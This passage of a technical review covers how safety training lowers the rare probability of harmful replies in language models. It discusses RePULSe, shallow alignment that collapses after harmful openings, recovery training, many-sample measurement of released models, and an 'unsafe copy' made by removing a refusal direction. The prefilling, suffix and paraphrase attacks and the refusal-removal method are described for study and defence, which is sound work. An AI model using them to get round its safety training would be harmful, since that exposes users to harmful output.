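GRPO can make some progress even when few groups contain both refusals and compliant replies. In *CHASE* (2026), Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 harmful requests that it already refused and about 800 disguised versions that it had answered. Most groups contained only refusals or only compliant replies, and the researchers report a gradient close to zero in both cases. The refusal rate on the disguised requests still rose from 0 to 48 percent. Rare refusals may have started the improvement, or training on the plain requests may have carried over to the disguised ones. The researchers then sampled many replies at a high temperature and used the best refusals for SFT.

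### A test in which the harmful probability is known

Zhao and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which bad replies are rare. They built a test small enough that they could calculate the total probability of a bad reply exactly. They used DistilGPT2 with a single prompt, "This man is a", and limited each output to two tokens. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list of mostly swear words. To get the total, they ran the model once for the first token and then once for each of the roughly 50,000 possible first tokens. The reward came from a separate classifier of toxic language, and this version of the test had no KL penalty.

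The researchers trained the model with PPO and with a leave-one-out policy-gradient method, drawing 500 outputs per step. Both methods cut the probability of a bad output quickly at first but reduced it little after that. A batch of 500 is more likely than not to contain a bad output only while each output has more than about a 0.14 percent chance of being bad, so the sampling argument implies some slowdown. All the experiments used Adam with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown can't be due to a shrinking learning rate or to plain gradient descent.

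The researchers' method gave a much lower probability of bad replies than the standard methods, but almost the same average reward. This is expected, because removing a rare kind of reply hardly changes an average. However, the test is artificial. By the end, typical outputs were phrases such as "member member", which the classifier happened to score well, so the models had little fluent behaviour to preserve.

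### Training a second model to find bad replies

Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, uses a second language model to look for bad replies. At each training step, the main model gets an ordinary policy-gradient update on its own replies. The second model, the *sampler*, generates likely failures for the same prompts, and a second update lowers their probability under the main model. A weight α sets the strength of this second update, and values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best.

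The sampler's target is the main model's distribution, reweighted towards low rewards:

target(y) ∝ P(y) × exp(−k × R(y))

This target has the same form as the optimum of KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with the main model as the reference model and the sign of the reward reversed. The constant k sets how strongly the target favours bad replies. In the running example with k = 10, if the main model's probability of a harmful reply is 0.1 percent, the target's is 96 percent. Because the target keeps the factor P(y), the sampler concentrates on failures that the main model could still plausibly produce.

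In the one-parameter model, a perfect sampler with α = 0.1 would raise s by about 0.096 per step at this point, while ordinary reinforcement learning raises it by 0.001 on average. The probability of a harmful reply would then fall almost exponentially instead of as 1/t. The advantage shrinks once harmful replies are much rarer than e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000, because refusals then make up most of the sampler's target distribution again.

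The choice of penalty also affects how hard training pushes on rare replies. RePULSe lowers the logarithm of a bad reply's probability instead of using a common alternative, the *unlikelihood* loss. That loss weights the update for each token roughly by the token's current probability, so it would push much less on rare failures than on common ones.

An earlier version of RePULSe failed because it scored the sampler's replies against each other. Almost all the replies were bad, so the least bad ones scored above average and became more probable. The main model soon learned to produce them. Chen and colleagues warn of the same problem in GRPO, where an unsafe reply can earn a positive score in a group that contains nothing better.

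### Why the sampler has a mass-covering objective

Zhao and colleagues train the sampler by minimising KL(target ‖ sampler), the mass-covering direction. They reason that ordinary training may only need to find one or a few kinds of good reply, but the sampler should find as many kinds of bad reply as possible. If it found only one kind, the main model would unlearn that kind and keep the rest. The textbook labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" are useful here because the sampler is imperfect and its target changes whenever the main model does.

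Choosing forward KL did not guarantee coverage, however. The target is too complex to sample from exactly, so the researchers drew replies from the sampler and weighted each by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the sampler. With one way of estimating the forward-KL gradient, this could cause a feedback loop, because if all the sampled replies to a prompt were the same, the update made that reply even more probable. The method they finally used has a second term that cancels the update in this case. Both versions minimise a forward KL and have the same average gradient, but the one without the second term gave worse results on the larger models.

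The researchers compared RePULSe with a version in which the main model served as its own sampler. RePULSe did better where bad outputs were rarest, as one would expect if the main model rarely produces the failures it needs to unlearn. The researchers do not report a comparison with a sampler trained by reverse KL, so their results do not show how much the mass-covering direction contributes.

### Results on two larger models

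The larger experiments trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct with outputs of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with outputs of up to 100. Both used 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke harmful replies. An output counted as bad if a reward model scored it below a chosen threshold, so the bad outputs included some nonsense as well as harmful replies.

| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
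| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad output | −5 | −7 |
| Penalty strength β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Samples per prompt in each pass | 5 | 4 |
| Outputs tested per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe draws two sets of replies per step, so each step takes about twice as much compute. To compensate, the researchers gave the standard methods four passes through the prompts and RePULSe only two, so that each method drew the same number of samples. They compared the methods by how well they traded off the rate of bad replies against the average return (the reward minus the KL penalty). With half as many updates, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off on Llama, and on SmolLM in the range where bad replies were rarest. One of the alternatives it beat adds an extra penalty to low rewards, which strengthens the push when the model produces a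 bad reply but doesn't make the model produce bad replies more often.

The researchers also report the average reward of the worst 0.01 percent of outputs for SmolLM and the worst 0.3 percent for Llama. They chose these cut-offs to match their thresholds, which suggests that bad outputs were about that common. At 0.01 percent, a test of 50,000 outputs would contain only about five bad ones, so the SmolLM comparison depends on averaging over ten runs.

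The odds rule suggests that the two tails have different explanations. If an acceptable reply scored 0, a bad output from SmolLM would have a reward gap of at least 5, or 25 times β. The optimum would then cut that output's odds by a factor of at least 7 × 10¹⁰, so perfect training would leave almost no tail. For Llama, the gap would be at least 7, but that is only 3.5 times β, which guarantees only a 33-fold cut. A noticeable tail could then remain even after perfect training. These figures depend on the assumed score of 0, and even acceptable replies may score badly on some prompts.

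Zhao and colleagues regard both models as nearly converged because doubling the training from two passes to four improved the standard methods only modestly. This is good evidence that the average return has nearly converged, but weaker evidence that the probability of rare harmful replies has. If that probability declines as 1/t, where t is training time, doubling the training only halves it, even when the optimum is still far away.

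In a final test, the researchers used an automated attack to find a ten-token suffix for each of ten harmful prompts. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 sampled replies was bad, so the test could detect harmful replies with probabilities of around one in a thousand. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, though on Llama mainly when α was high, and with only ten prompts the result is suggestive at most.

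### Costs and limits of RePULSe

With a KL penalty, pushing the probability of harmful replies below the optimum lowers the average return. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the two-token test with β = 10, RePULSe also showed this trade-off, but it produced fewer bad outputs than the method with extra penalties at a similar return. With β at 0.1 or 1, the results were essentially the same as without the KL penalty.

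Giving up half the updates hurts performance more when training is far from finished. In experiments with weaker KL penalties, which take longer to converge, RePULSe with two passes could beat the standard methods with two, but it fell far short of the standard methods with four. The researchers expect RePULSe to outperform them with enough computation, but they have not shown this for the larger models.

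The sampler may also have trouble learning if the starting model is so well trained that it almost never produces bad replies. The sampler would then have few examples to learn from at first, which is the difficulty it was meant to solve. The researchers did not test large models or long replies, and they warn that a capable sampler would itself be a harmful model that someone could steal or misuse.

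RePULSe also depends on the reward model to give harmful replies low scores. A harmful reply that wrongly scores as well as a refusal gets no extra weight in the sampler's target and does not count as bad in the evaluation. More thorough sampling can therefore reduce the probability of harmful replies that remains because training is unfinished, but it does not remove the probability that remains because of reward model errors.

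## Why does a reply that starts harmfully tend to continue that way?

A safety-trained model may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still comply once a reply has begun harmfully. The model can earn most of its reward by changing how its replies open. It then writes so few harmful openings that it gets little training on what should follow them. Researchers call the result *shallow safety alignment*. It contributes to the harmful tail because sampling sometimes produces a harmful opening, and the rest of the reply then depends on probabilities that training may hardly have changed.

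### Splitting the KL divergence by token

A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm in the KL divergence becomes a sum with one term per token:

KL(model ‖ anchor) = sum over positions of the average KL(model's next token ‖ anchor's next token)

The average at each position is over the model's own replies up to that point. A position adds nothing if the model and the anchor have the same next-token probabilities there. Even a large difference adds almost nothing if it arises only after an opening the model hardly ever writes.

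In the running example, cutting the harmful probability from 90 to 5.7 percent produces a KL divergence of 1.96 nats from the anchor. Suppose that every refusal opens with "I" and no harmful reply does. The model can then make the whole cut at the first token, by raising the probability of "I" from 0.10 to 0.943. The refusals that follow "I" keep the proportions they had under the anchor, as do the harmful replies that follow "Sure", so later tokens add nothing to the divergence.

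When refusals and harmful replies separate later, more of the divergence falls on later tokens. If half of the harmful replies also opened with "I", as in "I can help with that", the same optimum would have a divergence of about 0.47 nats at the first token and 1.48 nats at the token where those replies first differ from the refusals.

SFT on refusals allows the same shortcut because its loss has no terms for text that follows a harmful opening. Either method can meet its objective by making the harmful opening unlikely, without changing the probability of the rest of the reply given that opening.

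### What the optimum predicts after a harmful opening

At the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the probability of each continuation after any opening is its probability under the anchor, multiplied by exp(R/β) and rescaled. If every continuation is harmful and earns the same reward, the exp(R/β) factor cancels and the model continues as the anchor would, whatever the value of β. This also happens if the opening has already given away the harmful information, so that no ending could earn a better reward.

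The prediction changes if the anchor occasionally turns back to a refusal and the reward model scores the whole reply as highly as an ordinary refusal. The odds rule then applies to the continuation:

odds of recovery at the optimum = the anchor's odds of recovery × exp(Δ/β)

We assume in the table that the anchor recovers from a harmful opening once in a million times. The last column gives the probability of a harmful reply in the running example when the model writes the reply from the start.

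| Δ/β | Recovery after a harmful opening | Harmful probability from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.015% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.041% |
| 14 | 55% | 0.0007% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 0.000002% |

At Δ/β = 10, the objective's optimum is shallowly aligned. Harmful replies are rare, but a reply that has started harmfully continues that way 98 percent of the time. At Δ/β = 20, the optimum almost always recovers from a harmful start. If the anchor itself recovered 1 percent of the time, a much lower ratio would be enough, since a ratio of 10 would already raise the recovery rate to 99.6 percent.

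With a reward gap of 1 and a β of 0.001, the ratio is 1,000, and the optimum would recover from practically any opening. If a model trained with such a weak penalty keeps complying after a harmful opening, the cause is either too little training signal for learning recovery or a reward model that scores recovered replies too low, not the anchor. For example, if a recovered reply scored only 0.01 more than a fully harmful one, the ratio for recovery would again be 10.

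Training provides very little signal for recovering from a harmful opening. With Δ = 1 and β = 0.05, the optimal model begins about nine replies in a million harmfully and recovers in nearly all of them. A model that matched it everywhere else but continued like the anchor after a harmful opening would have a J only about 0.000003 lower. On-policy training would need more than 100,000 samples, on average, to draw a single harmful opening.

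### Evidence that safety depends on the first tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their pretrained versions. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, then measured the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained models at each token of those answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models predicted its next token much as the pretrained models did. The comparison covers all stages of tuning together, so it can't show whether SFT or reinforcement learning produced the pattern.

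The opening also strongly affected pretrained models. Without any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the instructions and Gemma-7B to 85.4 percent. Starting the reply with a short refusal phrase lowered the rates to between 2 and 16 percent for Llama and between 1 and 14 percent for Gemma, depending on the phrase. A pretrained model can therefore already complete most refusals, and safety training can prevent many harmful replies by teaching it to start one.

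Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered the instructions harmfully on its own, but it did so 42.1 percent of the time when its reply began with five harmful tokens and 57.0 percent of the time when it began with forty. The other 43 percent of replies that began with forty harmful tokens were not judged harmful. The model may have stopped answering harmfully, or the rest of the reply may have been too weak for the judge to count. Either way, a one-in-a-million chance of recovery is probably too pessimistic for this model.

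Qi and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning a chat model for another purpose affects its safety. Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. They then added a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to those of the original chat model and constrained later tokens only loosely. With this penalty, the rate rose to only 3.2 percent, and the summaries were almost as good. Protecting mainly the first five tokens preserved most of the model's safety, which strongly suggests that most of it depended on them.

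### Why would training leave later tokens alone?

Qi and colleagues suggest that models continue harmful replies because training rarely shows them how to stop. People who write example replies have no natural reason to refuse after starting to comply, so SFT data contain no such examples. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with refusals rarely produces a harmful opening for the reward to penalise. Later papers have tried to formalise this idea, drawing stronger conclusions from stronger assumptions.

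Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, tracks the expected harm of a reply as the model writes it. In the running example, where only refusals open with "I", the expected harm is 0.90 before the first token. It becomes 0 after "I" or 1 after "Sure", and later tokens don't change it. Young proves that a position contributes to the gradient of expected harm only through the covariance between the expected harm after the token at that position and the gradient of that token's log-probability. If every possible token at a position leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young calls the last position at which a token can still change the expected harm the *harm horizon*.

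Young concludes that shallow alignment is optimal under standard objectives and that better optimisation cannot fix it. This holds if the opening settles the harm, as in the case above where every continuation earns the same reward. But if the anchor has even a one-in-a-million chance of recovering, and recovery counts as harmless, the harm horizon lies later in the reply. The gradient after the opening is tiny but not zero, and the optimal policy can still recover if the penalty is weak enough.

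Young also proves that the optimum's KL divergence at each position is smaller where that position reveals less about harm, but only when the reward is small relative to the penalty. The reward in safety training is usually larger than that. The running example needs a Δ/β of 2.2 just to make refusals as likely as harmful replies. Young's proofs therefore explain well why the training signal fades, but they don't show that a weakly penalised optimum would be shallow.

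Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) assume in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once a refusal or a harmful reply is under way, the pretrained model gives the next token of that reply a probability close to 1. Training barely changes a softmax's output when one token is almost certain. They prove that, under this assumption, SFT and DPO mainly change the early tokens, provided that the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps.

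Lyu and colleagues' measurements only partly support their assumption. On 256 harmful instructions, the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but only to around 0.5. They call this a soft version of their assumption, since open-ended text has many acceptable next words. At 0.5, however, the bound in their proof is too loose to rule anything out. SFT raises a training token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the increase for a token with probability 0.5 is still more than half that for an opening token with probability 0.10. Some of that increase concerns wording and cancels out between examples, but the training signal weakens much less than the theorem implies.

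The DPO result is more relevant to recovery than the SFT result. DPO trains on the harmful reply as well as the refusal, so its loss includes tokens that follow a harmful opening. But that loss depends only on the probability of each whole reply, so training can lower it just by making the harmful opening unlikely.

Preference data may add to the problem. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the replies in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. They report that the signal separating preferred replies from the others often lies in the early tokens. A reward model trained on such data might score a reply mostly on its opening and add little to the score for refusing after a harmful start.

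Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) blame incomplete training in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that gradients weaken along a reply because later tokens depend on longer contexts, while early tokens influence every prediction after them. This is less convincing than the other two accounts, because a language model uses the same parameters at every position and the loss has a separate term for each token. In their main text, they measure KL divergence, not gradients. For Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts, the divergence from the pretrained model fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later.

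Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which, as the tuned model wrote, they lowered the score of each token that the pretrained model preferred more strongly than the tuned model did. When a reply began with four harmful tokens, this reduced the rate of harmful continuations from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and results on most tests of general ability changed only slightly. The adjustment exaggerates the changes that tuning had already made, much as a weaker KL penalty would. Safety training had apparently moved the probabilities of later tokens in the right direction, but not far enough.

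The tokens themselves are less informative about safety. They were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words, and if two models have different probabilities, one must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does.

### Does KL spread along the reply mean deeper safety?

At least one newer method produces a KL divergence that does not fade after the first few tokens. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) presents SEA, which repeatedly adjusts a reply at the time of use. The paper reports that the divergence between the initial and adjusted replies was spread evenly over all positions, and that words such as "cannot" and "illegal" appeared throughout the reply.

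An even spread of KL divergence across a reply doesn't establish that the model would recover from a harmful opening. In *SAVeR²*, for example, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess a request's safety before answering, and rewarded both the reasoning and the answer. Such a model is likely to differ from its original throughout the assessment, whether or not it would recover after starting to comply. Young argues that ordinary safety training on a reply's opening can also change later tokens, because all positions share parameters. Young therefore predicts that the later KL divergence could be well above zero while the chance of recovery stays close to the pretrained model's. Testing this would require measuring both quantities at the same positions.

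The decision to comply or refuse can also come before the reply. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, trained models to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then an explicit decision, and then the reply. Reinforcement learning mostly changed this brief deliberation. When the researchers forced the decision to be a refusal, the reply was safe every time, even before training. The token split explains why this can work. Once the decision settles the reward, training puts little pressure on the model to change anything after it.

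Ma and colleagues use shallowness rather than try to remove it. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the model's initial decision was correct. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average share of safe replies on five sets of harmful conversations rose from 66.3 percent with the new format alone to 90.4 percent after training. Refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest also rose, from 8.0 to 20.4 percent. Training the model to make a good initial decision still leaves open what it does after a wrong one.

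### Training on recovery examples

A more direct remedy is to train the model to refuse even after a reply has begun harmfully. Qi and colleagues did this with *recovery examples*, each consisting of a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful reply and then a refusal. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful beginning. The forward-KL average then includes openings that the model would hardly ever write itself, which solves the sampling problem.

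They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 sets of this kind. Half of the time they trained it on an ordinary refusal, and the other half on a refusal that came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. They also mixed in harmless instructions with the original model's own replies, to preserve its general behaviour. The table shows how often the model continued harmfully.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Original chat model | After recovery training |
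|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The KL divergence at later positions of harmful answers also rose. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

Recovery training also reduced harmful replies when nobody supplied a harmful opening. With varied sampling settings, the rate of successful attacks fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent on the same harmful instructions and from 84.3 to 1.0 percent on another set. This result is the most relevant to the harmful tail, although some of the improvement may come from the additional ordinary refusals in the training data.

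Lyu and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning the same chat model on ordinary refusals, on recovery examples that began with 50 harmful tokens, or on refusals with harmful text partway through. In the last kind, they put the harmful text where the current model most favoured continuing harmfully. The table gives the share of continuations that were harmful after 25 harmful tokens and after 100.

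| Training examples | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Recovery from partway through | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

The benefit came from the recovery examples, since ordinary refusals did not teach the model to recover. But learning to recover from a harmful opening carried over only partly to harmful text later in the reply. The model recovered mainly in situations like those it had trained on, the same limit that SFT has with unfamiliar prompts.

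Bach and colleagues tried another way to strengthen later tokens. They trained the model to give low scores to the tokens that the pretrained model preferred and to imitate an exaggerated version of the tuned model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 23.0 to 0.5 percent, only slightly below the 0.8 percent they measured for recovery examples. The method worked less well on newer models, where the rate fell from 90.1 to 14.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 96.1 to 16.4 percent for Qwen-3-8B, and only from 85.9 to 44.3 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

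Young proposes training recovery directly by adding a term to the objective that penalises the model whenever it fails to start a refusal after a harmful beginning. These beginnings come from a fixed collection, so the model gets a training signal even if it never writes one itself. Past the harm horizon, the optimum adds the term's weight to the log-odds that the next token starts a refusal. A weight of 10 would raise a one-in-a-million chance to 2.2 percent, as a Δ/β of 10 does for recovery in the earlier table. But if the weight shrinks by 5 percent per token, it is about 1.4 by the fortieth token, where it would raise the same one-in-a-million chance to four in a million.

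This objective rewards words that usually begin a refusal, such as "I" or "Sorry", but a model could also use those words to keep complying. Young adds that stopping midway may sometimes be worse than finishing a reply and giving context, and that a finite model may not be able to learn how to recover from every harmful beginning.

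## What do measurements show about harmful probability after safety training?

Safety-tuned models refuse most harmful requests on the first try, but many eventually give a harmful answer if the user keeps asking. Researchers have measured this in released models by sampling thousands of replies to each prompt. Controlled comparisons of training objectives mostly sample one to three replies per prompt, so they provide good evidence about common failures but little about rare ones.

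### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, to five released models. They used no attack prompts (text designed to get around safety training). For each request, they generated one greedy reply and 10,000 sampled replies at temperature 1. For three of the models, they also report results for 100 samples on a subset of 100 requests. The table gives the percentage of requests with at least one harmful reply.

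| Model | Greedy reply | 100 samples (subset) | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | – | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 11% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 17% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 5% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | – | 17.9% |

The number of samples changes which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but more after about 1,000.

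Such a reversal is possible because the models' harmful probability is distributed differently across requests. Suppose model A has a harmful probability of 5 percent on a tenth of requests and one in a million on the rest, while model B has 0.05 percent on every request. A user who sends each request once would get, on average, ten times as many harmful replies from A as from B. With 100 samples per request, A gives at least one harmful reply to about 10 percent of requests and B to about 5 percent. With 10,000 samples, A does so for about 11 percent of requests and B for about 99 percent.

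### From requests to replies

We therefore can't work out what share of replies are harmful from a figure of 74 percent after 10,000 samples. If each request counted in that 74 percent had a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply on each sample, fewer than one reply in 10,000 would be harmful on average.

The counts give a rough idea of how harmful probability varies between requests. A request has an even chance of producing a harmful reply within 10,000 samples if its harmful probability is about 0.007 percent, or one in 14,000. For an even chance within 100 samples, it must be about 0.7 percent. If the subset is representative, Llama-3.1-8B has a harmful probability above about 0.7 percent on a ninth of the requests and above about 0.007 percent on three quarters of them. Most requests would then fall between these two values, and a test with one reply per request would rarely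 find a harmful reply to them.

Even 10,000 sampled replies to a single request leave the probability of a harmful reply uncertain. Ten harmful replies give an estimate of 0.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. If none are harmful, the probability could still be as high as 0.03 percent.

### How much could the judge contribute?

Taking many samples also gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If it mislabels one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful, then after 10,000 samples, a request that produces only harmless replies has a 63 percent chance of being counted as producing a harmful one.

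The results for Olmo-3-7B limit how much of the table such errors could explain. If independent mistakes at a constant rate produced all of Olmo's 17.9 percent, the judge would have misjudged about one reply in 50,000. At that rate, about 68 percent of requests to Llama-3.1-8B would still have a truly harmful reply, compared with the measured 74 percent. To produce the whole 74 percent, the judge would have to misjudge about one Llama reply in 7,400. This is possible if Llama's refusals are harder to judge than Olmo's, but then the comparison between models would be unreliable too.

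The measurements also depend on what the judge counts as harmful. The judge, a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, is instructed to score how useful a reply would be to a malicious user. One Llama reply about forged identity documents warned that forgery is illegal, then offered "general steps". It scored 0.75, just high enough to count as harmful.

### Estimating rare probabilities with an unsafe copy

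Generating 10,000 replies per request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for having done so. They draw replies from a less safe copy of the model and estimate the original's harmful probability as

H ≈ average over sampled replies of [P_original(reply) / P_unsafe(reply)] × (1 if harmful, 0 if not)

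Suppose the original model replies harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe copy once in five. Out of 500 replies from the copy, about 100 are harmful. If each harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely under the copy as under the original, it gets a weight of 0.0005, and the estimated rate for the original is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original itself would have a 95 percent chance of containing no harmful reply.

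To make the unsafe copy, the researchers compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and removing part of the activation along this direction makes refusals less likely. To reduce the difference between the copy and the original, they either mix the two models' next-token probabilities or let the copy write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest. With the second method, the later tokens have the same probabilities in sampling as under the original model, so these probabilities cancel in the weight. This method suits models with shallow safety alignment.

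The researchers choose the settings by minimising the forward KL divergence from the harmful part of the original's distribution to the copy. The mass-covering direction is useful here, as it is for RePULSe's sampler, because the estimate would be too low if the copy missed some kinds of harmful reply.

They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests, then used them for all the requests. The estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. If every harmful reply had the same weight, as in the example, they would need thousands of times fewer. Real weights vary, so a few replies can dominate the estimate.

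The agreement is also little evidence that the smallest estimates are accurate. The researchers left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful reply, so they could check the method only down to probabilities of about one in 10,000. They report a harmful probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4 and exactly zero for the same request to Qwen2.5-7B. A softmax model can't have a probability of exactly zero, so the zero only means that none of the sampled replies was harmful. The Phi-4 value could be far too low if the unsafe copy missed the most likely harmful replies.

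### The same request in other words

Importance sampling made it practical to test many versions of each request. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the target model. Paraphrasing often changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the paraphrase with the highest estimate raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 19 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from about one in eight million to 28 percent.

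Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the researchers drew 100 new replies to the worst paraphrase of each request in the subset. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11 to 61 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4. These are ordinary samples, so errors in the importance weights can't explain the increase.

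Under the odds rule, such shifts are hard to explain as the optimum of a single objective. Paraphrasing Phi-4's xenophobia request raised the harmful odds by a factor of about 250,000. If Phi-4 were at the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, the paraphrase would have to raise the anchor's odds by that factor, lower Δ/β by 12.4, or do some of each. With β = 0.001, a drop of about 0.012 in the reward gap would be enough, but the gap for the original wording would then also have to be tiny. A simpler explanation is that training had limited transfer between prompts and lowered the harmful probability much more on some wordings than on others.

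The researchers also used their estimates to predict the highest harmful probability among the prompts a deployed model would receive. If a share F of prompts has a harmful probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if one prompt in a hundred has a harmful probability above 10 percent, a batch of 100 prompts has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one such prompt. Predictions from 30 percent of the paraphrases matched the remaining 70 percent well. However, the researchers split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both parts. The test therefore shows that the formula works for new wordings of familiar requests, which are easier to predict than new requests.

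### A hundred replies from Llama 2

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller test that shows how much the results depend on the judge. They sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, 100 times each and without attack prompts. The table gives the percentage of requests that each judge counted as successful.

| Judge | One reply | 100 replies |
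|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | – | about 42% |

Every request produced at least one reply without a listed refusal phrase, but some of these replies were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Such replies affect the manual figure least, though it rests on one researcher's subjective judgement. Nguyen and colleagues have not validated Qwen3-30B as a judge for this task. If the model wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of harmless replies, independently, it would count half of the requests as producing a harmful reply even if none did. The manual review mostly agreed with the model's flags, so most of the flagged cases are unlikely to be errors of this kind.

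The zeros in the first column don't contradict the second column, because harmful replies could still be quite frequent. If 50 requests produce no harmful reply in one try each, the average harmful probability could still be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The researchers also note that success within 100 tries is not an estimate of the probability per reply.

The sampling settings probably excluded some low-probability harmful replies. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally. At each step, the sampler kept at most the 40 most likely tokens, and only as many of those as were needed to reach 90 percent of the probability. If a refusal opening had more than 90 percent, no other opening was possible. Sampling from the full distribution might therefore have produced harmful replies beyond those found.

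### Why released models cannot show the effect of one objective

Developers usually train released models in several stages, starting with SFT, followed by preference training or reinforcement learning. Pretraining data, safety prompts and reward models also differ between developers. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B could come from any of these, so it is not evidence for or against either direction of KL divergence. Even two models from the same developer, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, differ by 25 percentage points after 10,000 samples.

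A model trained to the optimum with a weak KL penalty and an ordinary reward gap should give almost no harmful replies, but many of the measured probabilities are above one in 14,000. In models trained with a weak penalty, these harmful replies must therefore come from unfinished training or reward errors, and the measurements can't distinguish between the two.

### Forward, reverse and mixed KL on the same data

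To isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, researchers have to train the same model twice on the same data, changing only that direction. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model.

OPSA trains a model, the student, using a frozen copy of it as the teacher. The student writes a reply to a prompt. The teacher sees the same prompt and partial reply, plus an instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and help if it is harmless. At each token, training reduces the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. The student never sees the instruction, so it has to learn to behave this way without it.

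The researchers compared forward KL(teacher ‖ student), reverse KL(student ‖ teacher) and an equal mixture of the two. They trained all three versions on the same prompts with the same settings. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak contain harmful prompts, while XSTest and WildBenign contain harmless ones.

| | Before training | Forward | Reverse | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, HarmBench | 83.2% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
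| Harmful replies, StrongREJECT | 61.9% | 14.5% | 15.2% | 19.0% |
| Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | 52.6% | 19.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 3.2% | 9.9% | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| Harmless prompts refused, WildBenign | 0.2% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 7.6% |
| Composite safety score | 59.8 | 88.80 | 88.48 | 88.18 |

All three versions removed most of the harmful replies, and the differences between them are small compared with the effect of training. The composite score is 100 minus the average of the five error rates. Because three of the five tests measure harm, the score favours forward KL, which had the fewest harmful replies but refused the most harmless prompts. If harm and unnecessary refusal counted equally, the mixture would score 89.1 and the other two 89.0.

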